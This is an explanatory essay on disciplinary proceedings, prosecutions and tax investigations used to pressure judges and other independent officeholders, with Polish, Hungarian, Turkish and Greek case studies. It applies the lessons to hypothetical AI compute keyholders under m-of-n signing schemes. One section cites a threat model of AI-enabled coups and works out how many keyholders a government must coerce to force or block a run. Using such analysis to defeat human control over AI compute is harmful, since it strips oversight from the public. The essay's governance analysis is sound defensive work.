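# Disciplinary Proceedings, Prosecution and Intimidation of Independent Officeholders, and What They Mean for AI Keyholders

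## Independent officeholders, AI keyholders and pressure on individuals

An independent officeholder is someone whose decisions the government may not lawfully dictate. Judges are the best-documented example; others include central bankers, national statisticians and members of election commissions. The government usually pays these people and often helps choose them, but it may not tell a judge how to rule or a statistician what inflation rate to report.

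A bare prohibition would be easy to evade, so the post normally comes with protections for whoever holds it. For judges, the standard list is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985). It starts with security of tenure, the rule that an officeholder can be removed before the term ends only on listed grounds and by a set procedure. The accepted grounds are incapacity and behaviour that makes a judge unfit for the work. The law must also guarantee judges adequate pay and pensions, which makes it harder to cut a salary after an unwelcome ruling. Judges should be immune from civil suits for damages over what they do in court. A complaint against a judge should get a fair hearing under established standards of conduct, followed by an independent review, though impeachment by a legislature may be exempt from the review requirement. Many countries go further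 and leave discipline mostly to other judges.

Other officeholders have similar protections. EU law, for instance, lets a member state dismiss the governor of its central bank only if the governor commits serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions of the job. Statisticians tend to have less protection.

These protections guard the office, but they do little to shield the officeholder from pressure through their tax returns, house, relatives or reputation. Judges also answer to the criminal law like anyone else for offences outside their work. That rule is reasonable, but it leaves a government considerable scope to put pressure on them.

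### Changing the institution or pressing on its members

A government that keeps losing in court can change the court's structure or put pressure on individual judges. Structural changes include new appointment rules, extra seats, a lower retirement age and a narrower jurisdiction. Personal pressure leaves the rules in place but makes the job harder on particular judges.

Satterthwaite (2024), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, makes much the same distinction in *Safeguarding the independence of judicial systems* and then divides measures against individuals into two kinds. Some look like proper uses of the law, such as a prosecution, a disciplinary case, or a transfer to another court. Others look improper from the start, such as threats, detention without grounds, or officials calling a judge an enemy of the people.

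Structural measures are not always easy to distinguish from personal ones. Hungary passed a general rule lowering the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, and more than 200 judges left early. *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2020), by Satterthwaite's predecessor, García-Sayán, treats a similar Polish law as a "disguised" sanction on the judges it would have retired. Under his test, a disguised sanction must harm the judge's professional life, and its real aim must be to intimidate or interfere. A measure intended to punish alleged misconduct does not count, however unfair the hearing. The test therefore depends heavily on motive, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to prove.

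That difficulty is much of what makes pressure on individuals attractive. A court president who moves a judge to an unfamiliar department can cite efficiency, and a ministry that withdraws a threatened judge's police escort can cite the budget; García-Sayán describes both. Structural changes can also be presented as ordinary reform. Graver (2024), in *On judges when the rule of law is under attack*, points out that Norway and Slovakia both cut the number of their first-instance courts, with quite different implications for judicial independence. But a statute has a text, a date and a record of who voted for it, and a constitutional court can examine it, whereas tax secrecy may keep the file from a tax audit of one judge closed.

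Personal pressure also needs no new law. Every state already has a criminal code, a tax office and some way of disciplining judges, and a government can use them without a vote in parliament as long as someone is willing to open a case. This advantage is easy to overstate, because a government may first have to change the rules to gain control over that person, as Poland's did with judicial discipline. Elsewhere, politicians already had ways to apply pressure. *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts*, a study of Russia and Ukraine around the turn of the century, found that politicians in both countries had the same informal ways of reaching judges, starting with private conversations about pending cases, even though the countries' formal institutions may have differed.

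Punishing some people can also change the behaviour of others who see it happen, which is called a chilling effect. Poland has roughly 10,000 judges, and no government could prosecute them all, but it may not need to. García-Sayán warns that a sanction on one judge can discourage others from similar work. Satterthwaite, citing a 2021 judgment on Poland by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which rules on EU law, writes that such a deterrent is likely to influence the content of judges' decisions. This is a legal prediction, not a measurement of how decisions changed.

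A fair amount of the evidence on personal pressure is soft because it relies on people who chose to respond, and those with a grievance are presumably more inclined to do so. García-Sayán drew on 57 replies to a questionnaire, and Satterthwaite on some 90 submissions and online consultations. Llanos, Tibi Weber and colleagues (2016) were more systematic in *Informal Interference in the Judiciary in New Democracies*, using interviews across six African and Latin American cases to ask what politicians did to sitting judges. That seems a sensible way to study conduct that leaves few written records. Llanos and colleagues still describe the subject as under-researched.

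### From a decision to its consequences

Individual cases differ a lot, but events tend to follow much the same order. Someone in an independent post makes, or looks likely to make, a decision the government dislikes. The decision is attributed to that person by name. The person then faces, or is threatened with, a disciplinary charge, a tax investigation, an arrest or a month of hostile headlines. Finally, the officeholder complies, resigns, is removed, or resists by staying in the post and deciding as before.

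Proceedings can put pressure on an officeholder without ending in a conviction. García-Sayán uses the term "judicial harassment" for disciplinary cases, civil suits and prosecutions brought maliciously, and often simultaneously, to make a judge drop a case, move to another court or quit. Some of these proceedings stay open for years. This keeps up pressure that an acquittal would end, and it requires almost nothing of the people who brought the case.

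Compliance is the hardest outcome to observe. Resignations and removals are recorded, but a judge who rules for the government may have been frightened or may have thought the government was right, and the judgment will read the same either way. A government gains much more from getting rid of an officeholder if it can influence who comes next.

A corrupt judge caught by honest prosecutors goes through nearly the same steps as a judge pursued over a ruling, except that the case began with a bribe. Officials who pressure a judge for political reasons will naturally say they are responding to a bribe.

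### What an AI keyholder would do

An AI keyholder is a person who must give cryptographic approval, alone or with others, before anyone can use specified AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The post is hypothetical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of such a system for training runs and rates the idea speculative. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. Sharing control of compute with keyholders is one way to make access less exclusive. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compare shared control to the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when several authorized people act together.

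An AI keyholder might approve training runs with a private key, a long secret number probably stored on a small device. If she agrees to a request to start a certain run on certain chips, the device uses her key to compute a digital signature on that exact request. Anyone can check the signature against her public key, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key, and it cannot be used to approve a different run. The system that controls the chips keeps them locked until it receives enough valid signatures.

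The simplest way to require more than one keyholder is a computer that runs only after several users have entered their passwords, an example from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). If every user must enter a password, a single forgotten one keeps the computer from running. Under m-of-n authorization, any m of the n keyholders are enough.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, a run needs signatures from any three of five keyholders, here called Ana, Ben, Chen, Dora and Emil. If Ana, Chen and Emil sign, the run starts even if Ben and Dora refuse. If only Ana and Chen sign, it does not start. Ten different groups of three can authorize a run, and the system still works when one or two keyholders are ill or have lost their keys.

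If three of five keyholders must sign, a government that wants to force through a run all five oppose has to get three of them to sign. To block a run all five support, it also has to stop three, because two refusals leave three willing signers. In general, when m of n keyholders must sign, forcing approval takes m people and blocking it takes n − m + 1. Moving to 4 of 5 therefore makes a forced approval harder (four people) and a forced refusal easier (two). These numbers are the most a government would need. If Ana and Ben would have signed anyway under the 3-of-5 rule, the government needs only one more person and can put all its pressure on whoever looks weakest.

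If three of the five keyholders are imprisoned and not replaced, no run can start, because the remaining two cannot supply the three required signatures. If the government names the three replacements, it may get the signatures it needs.

Cryptography prevents forgery, but it can't prevent a keyholder from being pressured into signing, for example by having her brother fired. If a government knows who she is, it can pressure her in the same ways it can pressure a judge, through her taxes, her employer, or perhaps her mortgage or residence permit. Her position might well be weaker than a judge's. A judge has tenure, some immunity and usually a professional association, whereas a keyholder would have only the protections that the scheme's designers had managed to put into law or contract. Her choice may also be easier to trace, since an ordinary digital signature shows whose key made it. Some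 schemes split one key into shares and produce a joint signature that does not reveal which holders took part, although the people running the system may still know.

Judges' experience can show how pressure reaches a named person and what helps that person hold out. It is a weaker guide to how well keyholders would judge a training run, because judges give reasons and a higher court can often correct them, while a keyholder says yes or no, possibly within hours.

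### Hungary, Turkey and Poland

The political background matters because the three governments did not start from the same position.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. Much of what followed was structural, and Graver lists new rules for appointing constitutional judges, the lower retirement age, and a reorganized court administration that gave the parliamentary majority control over appointments and discipline. The government also ended the term of the chief justice, András Baka, three years early. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Renewed smear campaigns against judges show lack of guarantees* recounts that the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears individuals' complaints against member states of the Council of Europe, found in 2016 that Baka's public criticism had prompted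 his removal.

After Orbán had governed for sixteen years, Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat him in April 2026. Tisza won 54 percent of the vote and, under the same electoral rules that had favoured Fidesz, 70 percent of the seats, according to *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026). Magyar took office in May and began removing Orbán-era appointees. The chief prosecutor resigned in July, "under pressure" according to Euronews' *Hungary prosecutor resigns under pressure in political win for Magyar* (2026). President Tamás Sulyok refused to resign, so parliament ended his term by constitutional amendment and in August elected Baka to succeed him, as ABC News reported in *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026).

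The latest dispute concerns András Varga Zs., president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. Six members of the National Judicial Council, the judges' self-governing body, have asked Baka to find him unworthy of office, and parliament could then remove him by a two-thirds vote, according to Portfolio's *Rendkívüli ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (2026). Among other things, the council objects that he appointed presiding judges without open competition. Two of those judges resigned on December 3, blaming the council for undermining confidence in the court, according to Czinkóczi's *Lemondtak Varga Zs. András emberei a Kúrián* (2026). Magyar's government says that removing Orbán's appointees restores democratic norms, while Fidesz calls the government's policies tyrannical. Hungary therefore has cases from before and after a change of power, and the recent ones are harder to classify.

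On 17 December 2013, Turkish police detained dozens of people, including the sons of three cabinet ministers, in a corruption investigation of the government. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, called the investigation a plot by followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose movement had been Erdoğan's ally. The authorities moved police officers and prosecutors off the cases, and the investigation collapsed the following year. After a failed military coup in July 2016, the government again blamed Gülen's movement and declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. According to García-Sayán, emergency measures led to the dismissal of around 30 percent of the country's judges and prosecutors.

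Poland's Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. It never had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it worked through ordinary statutes. According to Graver, it changed the Constitutional Tribunal first, then the council that helps appoint judges, and later the Supreme Court and the ordinary judges. From 2018 until parliament abolished it in 2022, the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber decided disciplinary cases against judges and could lift their immunity. Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December promising to undo the changes. Allies of Law and Justice kept the presidency and its veto power, with Andrzej Duda in office until August 2025 and Karol Nawrocki after him.

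## Disciplinary proceedings against judges in Poland

Before the Law and Justice party took office in 2015, Poland had long disciplined judges mostly through other judges. Laws the party passed in 2017 changed who ran the process. By the end of 2018 the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, had some influence over nearly everyone who could accuse, try or suspend a judge. He was also prosecutor general, so criminal prosecutors answered to him.

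### Who could accuse, try and suspend a judge

Disciplinary commissioners prosecute disciplinary cases against judges. The minister appointed the chief commissioner for the ordinary courts and two deputies, and the chief commissioner appointed the local deputies at regional and appeal courts. Ziobro filled the three top posts on 4 June 2018, as Wolny, Kalisz and Szuleka recount in *The cost of a "reform"* (2022). He made Piotr Schab chief commissioner, with Przemysław Radzik and Michał Lasota as deputies. All three were judges, though *Judges under fire* describes them as little known in that role. It appeared on ruleoflaw.pl, which reports on the Polish courts in English and openly sides with the judges the commissioners pursued.

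A commissioner began with a preliminary inquiry, on his own initiative or at the request of an authority such as the minister. He asked the judge for a written explanation, then dropped the matter or brought charges. Charges went to a disciplinary court attached to one of the appeal courts. The minister picked the judges of these courts for six-year terms, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec zakazu dla sędziów. Resort Waldemara Żurka chce wykonać głośny wyrok* (2026). The president of the Disciplinary Chamber decided which court would try a particular case.

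According to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Disciplinary proceedings against judges and prosecutors* (2022), the accused judge, the commissioner, the minister and the National Council of the Judiciary could all appeal to the Disciplinary Chamber. The minister could therefore challenge a judge's acquittal. The Chamber was supposed to rule within two months, and nobody could appeal its ruling.

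Ziobro's influence on the Chamber itself was less direct. The law excluded judges already serving on the Supreme Court, so every member was a new appointee. The president of Poland appointed them on the judicial council's proposal, and no court could review the appointments. Judges used to elect fifteen of the council's 25 members, but a law of December 2017 gave that power to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, where Law and Justice had a majority. After the change, 23 of the 25 members came from political bodies or owed their election to them, according to a CJEU count quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Tuleya v. Poland (No. 2)* (2021).

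The Chamber could impose penalties ranging from a warning to dismissal. Its powers over judges not yet found guilty by any court mattered more in practice. A Polish judge cannot be prosecuted or arrested without a court's consent, and from 2020 the Chamber decided requests for that consent both at first instance and on appeal. If it allowed a prosecution for an intentional offence, the law required it to suspend the judge and cut their pay by 25 to 50 percent during the suspension.

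A court president or the minister could act faster, by barring a judge from work for up to a month until the Chamber looked at the case. Ziobro had dismissed almost 150 court presidents and deputy presidents by February 2018, so many of the people with this power owed him their posts. The minister still has this power, and the current minister, Waldemar Żurek, used it in October 2026 to bar Schab, Radzik and Lasota from work for a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Schab, Radzik i Lasota mieli podszywać się pod rzeczników dyscyplinarnych sędziów* (2026).

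### The muzzle law

On 19 November 2019 the CJEU set out how a national court should assess whether the judicial council and the Disciplinary Chamber were independent. Poland's Supreme Court applied the test on 5 December and concluded that the council was not independent of the legislature and the executive, and that the Chamber was not a court. On 20 December the Sejm adopted the amendments that critics call the muzzle law, which took effect on 14 February 2020.

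The law prohibited courts from questioning the legitimacy of other courts or of constitutional bodies, including the judicial council, and from assessing whether a judge's appointment was lawful. Judges now committed a disciplinary offence if they questioned a judge's appointment, refused to administer justice, or did anything that could seriously obstruct a judicial body. Judges and prosecutors also had to declare which associations they belonged to, and the authorities published the declarations.

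The ban on questioning appointments left some judges with no lawful option. A party to a lawsuit might argue on appeal that the lower-court judge was appointed through the remade council and so is not lawfully a judge. EU law sometimes requires the appeal court to examine that argument, as the CJEU confirmed in June 2023 when it ruled against the muzzle law. But under the Polish statute, a judge who examined it committed a disciplinary offence. Wolny and colleagues put the number of judges appointed through the council in its first four years at about 2,000, so the problem could arise in almost any court.

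Law and Justice argued that a legal system cannot work if every judge may decide who else is a judge. That worry was reasonable. In January 2020, 59 Supreme Court judges declared that any panel including one of their Court's new appointees was improperly constituted. They exempted earlier judgments, except the Disciplinary Chamber's, presumably to avoid chaos. But the worry does not justify punishing individual judges. Marek Antas, who heads an association of graduates of the national school for judges, sees no good grounds for challenging colleagues' appointments, yet he told Rzeczpospolita, in *Koniec ustawy kagańcowej. Waldemar Żurek odsuwa neosędziów od sądzenia dyscyplinarek* (2026), that correcting rulings that do so is a job for a higher court, not a disciplinary one.

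### Igor Tuleya

Igor Tuleya is a criminal judge at the Warsaw Regional Court. His case began with a dispute in parliament, which the European Court of Human Rights describes in *Tuleya v. Poland*. In December 2016 opposition members blocked the speaker's rostrum in the Sejm, and the speaker moved the session to another hall, where the majority passed the 2017 budget. Opposition members complained to prosecutors that officials had kept them out of the debate and that too few members might have been present for a valid vote. Prosecutors closed the investigation in August 2017, and Tuleya, sitting alone, heard an appeal against that decision on 18 December.

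Two television channels asked to record the session. Tuleya consulted the prosecutor and the members' representatives, heard no objection and agreed. He then ordered prosecutors to continue the investigation. While giving his reasons, he quoted witness testimony and said that some members of the majority might have testified falsely. The same day Krystyna Pawłowicz, a member of that majority, told a news site she hoped Tuleya would be the first judge to face proceedings in the new Disciplinary Chamber. The Sejm had passed the law creating the chamber ten days earlier.

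In January 2018 national prosecutors began investigating whether Tuleya had disclosed secret material by letting the cameras in. In April the Warsaw prosecutor closed the budget investigation for the second time.

That summer, the commissioners Lasota and Radzik opened five preliminary inquiries into Tuleya, covering a television interview, the December hearing, two public meetings and a question he had referred to the CJEU. They asked who had organized one of the meetings, in Gdańsk, and whether politicians had attended. Tuleya had asked the CJEU whether Poland's new disciplinary rules were compatible with EU law. Lasota called this a possible "judicial excess" and asked him to explain it. Lasota also questioned Tuleya as a witness, without a lawyer, about a judge in Łódź who had sent the court a nearly identical question. The CJEU eventually declared both questions inadmissible, but added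 that national law may not expose judges to discipline for referring questions to it. The government later said that the commissioners had found no grounds for a charge in any of the five inquiries, but Tuleya said that nobody had told him they were over.

The criminal case went further, and in February 2020 prosecutors asked the Disciplinary Chamber to lift Tuleya's immunity for an offence that carries up to three years in prison. On 9 June Jacek Wygoda, a member of the chamber sitting alone, refused. He reasoned that the law allowed a presiding judge to open such a session to the public and the press, and that a judge could not commit the offence by revealing material during court proceedings.

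Prosecutors appealed, and on 18 November 2020 a panel of three other members reversed Wygoda's decision by two votes to one. In the panel's view, "court proceedings" started only with an indictment, so the file was still secret and Tuleya should have given his reasons in general terms. The panel accepted that he had not harmed the public interest, but it lifted his immunity, suspended him and cut his pay by 25 percent, the legal minimum. Two days before the ruling, Ziobro had made Schab, the chief commissioner, president of Tuleya's court as well, and Schab enforced the suspension immediately. Ziobro defended the decision on the radio, saying that Tuleya had clearly broken the law and that everyone was equal before it.

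Prosecutors then summoned Tuleya three times to hear the charge. Each time, he stood outside their building at a demonstration and told reporters that he would not go in. The prosecutors asked the Chamber for permission to arrest him. On 22 April 2021 Adam Roch, another member sitting alone, refused because he saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime. Roch noted that prosecutors had never specified which information was secret, and that the prosecutor in charge of the budget case had testified that the broadcast did not harm it.

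Prosecutors appealed again, but several of the Chamber's judges withdrew and it never formed a panel. The body that replaced the Chamber dismissed the appeal on 29 November 2022 and ended the suspension. Of the four decisions on whether there was reason to suspect Tuleya of a crime, only the one from November 2020 went against him, but it kept him off the bench for just over two years without a trial. In July 2023, with the criminal case still open, the European Court of Human Rights found that the measures could be regarded as a "disguised sanction" for his public criticism.

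### Paweł Juszczyszyn

Paweł Juszczyszyn, a district judge in Olsztyn on secondment to the regional court there, faced disciplinary proceedings after requesting documents. On 20 November 2019, the day after the CJEU set out its test of independence, he was considering an appeal against a ruling by a judge appointed through the remade judicial council. Candidates for the council needed the signatures of 25 judges or 2,000 citizens, but the Sejm had not published the names of those who signed for the successful candidates. Juszczyszyn ordered the Sejm's administration to hand over the lists. If the council's members had not been eligible, the appointments made through it might not be valid either.

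The minister ended Juszczyszyn's secondment within days. The commissioners brought disciplinary charges against him, and the president of the district court, Maciej Nawacki, barred him from work for a month. Nawacki was a member of the council, so one of the lists was for his own candidacy.

As with Tuleya, the Disciplinary Chamber first ruled for Juszczyszyn and then reversed itself on appeal. It let him return to work in December 2019, but on 4 February 2020 a different panel suspended him indefinitely and cut his pay by 40 percent. The muzzle law was not yet in force, but the older offence of compromising the dignity of the office was vague enough for the commissioners to use against him. Ten days after the suspension, the speaker of the Sejm published the lists, which contained the information Juszczyszyn had asked for. Roch, who had refused to let prosecutors arrest Tuleya, lifted the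 suspension in May 2022. The ECtHR later held that the authorities had acted against Juszczyszyn with a hidden purpose.

Suspension is normally meant to keep a judge suspected of serious misconduct away from litigants until the case is over. In these two cases it was the main punishment. By the time the suspensions ended, Tuleya had lost about six months' salary to pay cuts and Juszczyszyn about eleven, before any repayment. Neither man could know in advance how long his pay would be reduced.

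### How many judges the commissioners pursued

Very few judges were suspended this way. ruleoflaw.pl's *Judge Maciej Ferek returns to adjudication* (2023) names six judges the Chamber suspended over their rulings: Juszczyszyn, Tuleya, Krzysztof Chmielewski, Piotr Gąciarek, Maciej Rutkiewicz and Maciej Ferek. All six were reinstated. At least a dozen other motions to suspend judges were still pending in March 2023.

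More judges faced an inquiry, a charge or some other reprisal. Iustitia, an association of about 3,500 judges, listed 34 judges and 36 prosecutors who had suffered "harsh reprisals" between 2015 and 2019, according to DW's *Poland* (2020). The website ruleoflaw.pl counted 43 judges by January 2020, or about one Polish judge in 230. Both counts come from the judges' side of the dispute, and Iustitia's combines disciplinary cases with demotions and transfers to lower courts.

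Counting charges would be less informative, because a commissioner can split one complaint into many charges. In 2019 Polish state television reported that Judge Monika Frąckowiak was accused of 37 professional offences, according to an opinion article on Euronews (2019).

Nobody seems to have published a full tally of charges and their outcomes, so the share that ended in a final penalty is unknown. The better-documented cases suggest that it was low among judges who had criticized the reforms. None of the five inquiries into Tuleya led to a charge. A local commissioner accused Dominik Czeszkiewicz, a member of the judges' association Themis, of errors at work and later dropped the charges, according to ruleoflaw.pl's *How independent judges are harassed in PiS's and Ziobro's Poland*. A disciplinary court acquitted another judge, Dariusz Mazur, in June 2024. The judicial council appealed,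 but its new members withdrew the appeal in September 2026, as the pro-Law and Justice outlet Niezalezna.pl reported in *Wiceminister może odetchnąć z ulgą. KRS właśnie... uratowała go przed dyscyplinarką*. By then Mazur was a deputy justice minister. These cases all drew coverage, however, and a reprimand for a little-known judge in a small town would probably have gone unnoticed.

### The government's case for the reform

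Law and Justice said that it was making a closed profession accountable. Jarosław Kaczyński, the party's leader, complained in 2016 that courts sometimes bowed to gangsters while a nursing-home resident went to prison over an unpaid instalment on a television. When Iustitia published its list in 2020, the deputy justice minister Michał Wójcik called it an "unprecedented attack" and said that judges wanted to be a caste above everyone else. Maria Szczepaniec, who heads the chamber that replaced the Disciplinary Chamber, argues more specifically that a narrow group of judges had for years decided who got appointed and promoted, and that the 2017 reform disturbed that arrangement. Rzeczpospolita summarizes her view in *Odciąć ministra od wpływu na obsadę sądów dyscyplinarnych. Projekt Żurka do poprawy* (2026).

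The argument has some force, because professions that police themselves are often too easy on their own members, and there is a good case for involving outsiders in discipline. If the commissioners had mainly pursued bribery, drunk driving and chronic delay, the minister's powers would still have been dangerous, but he could have cited results in their defence.

Most of the charges against the judges on these lists were of a different kind. Wolny and colleagues found that from 2018 the commissioners opened cases against judges who actively defended the rule of law, over the content of their judgments, their public speeches and their comments on the reforms. These charges have no bearing on whether courts are soft on gangsters. The guest list of a public meeting in Gdańsk also seems unlikely to help a commissioner find corrupt judges.

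Some of the early charges concerned ordinary work, such as late written reasons for judgments. Those are harder to dismiss, because Polish courts are slow and litigants suffer for it. One test would be whether equally slow judges who had kept quiet about the reforms also faced charges, but no such comparison seems to exist. The lists also leave out judges whom the commissioners pursued for plain misconduct, so they are not evidence that the system never did anything useful.

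The reforms as a whole did not make the courts faster. The average case took 7.1 months in 2021, about 66 percent longer than in 2015. The pandemic explains part of the delay, but the average had already passed seven months in 2019.

### After the Disciplinary Chamber

On 15 July 2022, while the EU was withholding recovery money over the treatment of judges, Parliament replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a Chamber of Professional Liability. The new chamber had to review the old one's suspensions whether or not the judge asked, but it could review a decision to lift immunity only at the judge's request. Tuleya could therefore return to work in November 2022 while still facing prosecution.

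Maciej Ferek, a civil judge in Kraków, was the last to return. In three rulings in July and October 2021, he had relied on judgments of the CJEU and the ECtHR to contest earlier decisions by judges appointed through the remade council. The president of his court, Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, barred him from work for a month. Radzik then brought a disciplinary charge for each ruling, although the CJEU had ordered Poland in July to stop applying the provisions involved. On 16 November the Disciplinary Chamber suspended Ferek indefinitely on half pay, without notifying him of the hearing. Wygoda, who had protected Tuleya's immunity the year before, sat on that panel. The court had to redistribute Ferek's 200 unfinished cases among his colleagues.

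The new chamber ended Ferek's suspension on 28 March 2023. It held that a court president may bar a judge caught committing a crime or damaging the court's standing, but not over a ruling. Ferek did not attend the hearing because he considered the new chamber unlawful too, and one of the three people deciding his case owed his Supreme Court seat to the remade council. He told ruleoflaw.pl that the suspension had changed nothing and that he would keep applying European judgments. In October 2026 a deputy commissioner opened a disciplinary case against Pawełczyk-Woicka over her part in the affair, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Dyscyplinarka dla byłej szefowej KRS. Pawełczyk-Woicka* (2026).

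The muzzle law is still in force. Donald Tusk's government drafted a repeal in March 2025, but split the bill and passed only an unrelated part about trainee judges in family courts. The justice ministry published a new draft on 18 August 2026. It would remove the ban on questioning appointments, the related offences and the duty to declare memberships. The minister could no longer choose commissioners freely, and they would come from candidates nominated by assemblies of appeal-court judges. Three-judge panels, drawn by lot at the appeal courts, would replace the disciplinary courts that the minister staffs.

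Judges welcomed most of the draft. Bartłomiej Przymusiński, Iustitia's president, told Rzeczpospolita that three years was far too long to wait for it, and objected that it leaves the Chamber of Professional Liability in place. Some judges object to a provision that would keep people appointed through the remade council off disciplinary panels, which they call segregation. Rzeczpospolita reported on 6 October that a commission of experts on court law had found a more basic fault. Every panel would have to include one judge whom the minister had seconded to the appeal court, so the minister would still influence who tries each case.

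The ministry was then still collecting comments. Parliament has not yet passed the bill, and President Karol Nawrocki may block it. Parts of the bill rely on a distinction between old and new judges, which he rejects. Until the bill becomes law, the rules as written still make it a disciplinary offence for a Polish judge to examine whether a colleague's appointment was lawful.

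## Tax, property and criminal investigations of individual officials

Unlike Poland's disciplinary commissioners, who could pursue only judges, tax inspectors and prosecutors can investigate almost anyone, and their investigations can cover the years before a person took office. This makes tax and criminal investigations useful against statisticians and central bankers, who have no disciplinary court above them.

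### Pressure before any charge

An investigation of this kind often starts with old private records. An official in her fifties has probably signed decades of tax returns, a few mortgage applications and many declarations of assets and outside income. The state already holds most of these and can get the rest from a bank.

Suppose one such document in twenty contains an error, and an official has thirty on file. The chance that all thirty are clean is 0.95 to the thirtieth power, or about 21 percent, so an investigator who reads them all has a 79 percent chance of finding an error. The error rate is invented, but even if it were much lower, an investigator who could search the files of a whole board would still have a good chance of finding one. An ordinary fraud case begins with a suspicious document and leads to a person. When an investigator starts with an official instead, an error is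 weak evidence that the official is less honest than her colleagues.

Prosecutors usually keep quiet about a case until they bring a charge, partly to protect people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. A government that wants an official to resign has a strong reason to publicize the investigation early. She then faces questions from reporters while her lawyers are probably telling her to say as little as possible. Her legal fees start on the first day, and she may have to pay them herself, while the state pays the investigators. Investigators also call her bank, her accountant and perhaps her relatives.

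Once the file is open, politicians can say that someone under investigation should not be setting interest rates or deciding cases, without having to prove the allegation. This sounds responsible, but the reasoning is circular if the same government asked for the investigation.

The usual name for this effect comes from *The Process Is the Punishment* (1979), the American political scientist Malcolm Feeley's study of a lower criminal court in New Haven. He found that for people accused of petty offences, the lost wages, bail and lawyers' fees often outweighed the sentence. These costs came from the ordinary running of the court, not from any attempt to persecute the defendants. A government can impose the same costs deliberately, even when the evidence is too weak to convict.

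A small but real fault serves this purpose as well as a false charge, and it is often safer for the accuser, because an official may be able to disprove a false charge. If she did tick the wrong box, she has to admit it, and her defenders have to argue that it does not matter, which is a weaker position than innocence. Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the attempted dismissal of a central banker, implies that the pressure begins before any investigation. He wrote that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors of the central bank would know it, and the knowledge would affect what they said and how they voted.

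Some private faults do matter, of course. A central banker who knowingly lied to a lender has done something relevant to the job.

### Waldemar Żurek

Waldemar Żurek, a judge in Kraków, was the spokesman of Poland's National Council of the Judiciary until 2018. In that post he regularly criticized Law and Justice's changes to the courts, so the government objected to his public statements rather than to a ruling. In his August 2018 complaint to the ECtHR, he said that the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had reviewed his declaration of assets and collected his bank data, and that its officers had visited his accountant at her office. The tax authorities had also carried out an audit.

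Officially, such a review is routine, because Polish judges must declare their assets and the bureau checks whether the declarations are accurate. Since a review is not an accusation, Żurek had nothing to rebut and could only wait for it to end.

In the same period, the authorities also inspected his work as a judge and lifted the confidentiality of his declaration of assets. The president of his court dismissed him as its spokesman, a separate post from the one at the council. The law that remade the council also ended his term there early, and no court could review the termination.

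The ECtHR ruled for Żurek on 16 June 2022 in *Żurek v. Poland*. It found that Poland had denied him access to a court to challenge the end of his council term and had violated his freedom of expression. Each measure against him had an innocent explanation on its own, but in ruling on freedom of expression the court considered them together and concluded that they could amount to a strategy to intimidate or even silence him.

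Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the Polish judge on the panel, disagreed with part of this, arguing in his separate opinion in *Affaire Żurek c. Pologne* that a court president may choose a spokesman freely, so the dismissal should not count as interference with Żurek's speech. He still counted the audit, the inspection and the release of the declaration as interference. He also quoted the majority's "serious doubts" about whether the authorities had pursued any legitimate aim.

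The Court awarded Żurek damages nearly four years after he applied. The audit does not seem to have led to a criminal charge, and it did not stop him from criticizing the government. He became justice minister in July 2025.

### Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund, took over Greece's newly independent statistical office, ELSTAT, in August 2010. Greece had just received its first bailout, after years of reporting deficits that were far too low. In November he sent revised figures for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which accepted them. The revision put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6 percent.

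His legal troubles began in September 2011. According to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, he was then repeatedly accused, investigated and tried. The main allegation, a felony if true, was that he had inflated the deficit and so helped to justify harsher austerity. Greek courts dismissed the charge more than once, but it was revived, and the proceedings on it did not end until 2019.

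The charge that led to Georgiou's conviction was procedural. He had sent the figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them, and prosecutors called this a breach of duty. *A black spot in the Greek judiciary* (Xafa, 2023) recounts that a court unanimously acquitted him. An appeal court then convicted him in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

Prosecutors could win this case without showing that the deficit figure was wrong, and nobody disputed that he had skipped the vote. He argued in his defence that European rules on statistics make the head of the office solely responsible for releasing figures. Such a rule makes sense because board members could otherwise bargain over the size of the deficit.

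Georgiou also lost a case over a 2014 press release in which he asked why he was being prosecuted for figures that Eurostat had fully accepted, when the Greek courts had never investigated the faulty earlier ones. Nikolaos Stromblos, a former ELSTAT executive and a witness for the prosecution, sued him. In 2017 a court found Georgiou guilty of simple slander, which in Greek law covered true statements that damage someone's reputation. According to *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, he faced confiscation of his property if he did not pay a large sum in compensation. The Supreme Court suspended the penalty in January 2023, and Stromblos later gave up the suit. In May the court annulled the 2021 appeal ruling against Georgiou, as Amstat News reported. The government did not control this private lawsuit, but it would not have existed without the prosecution.

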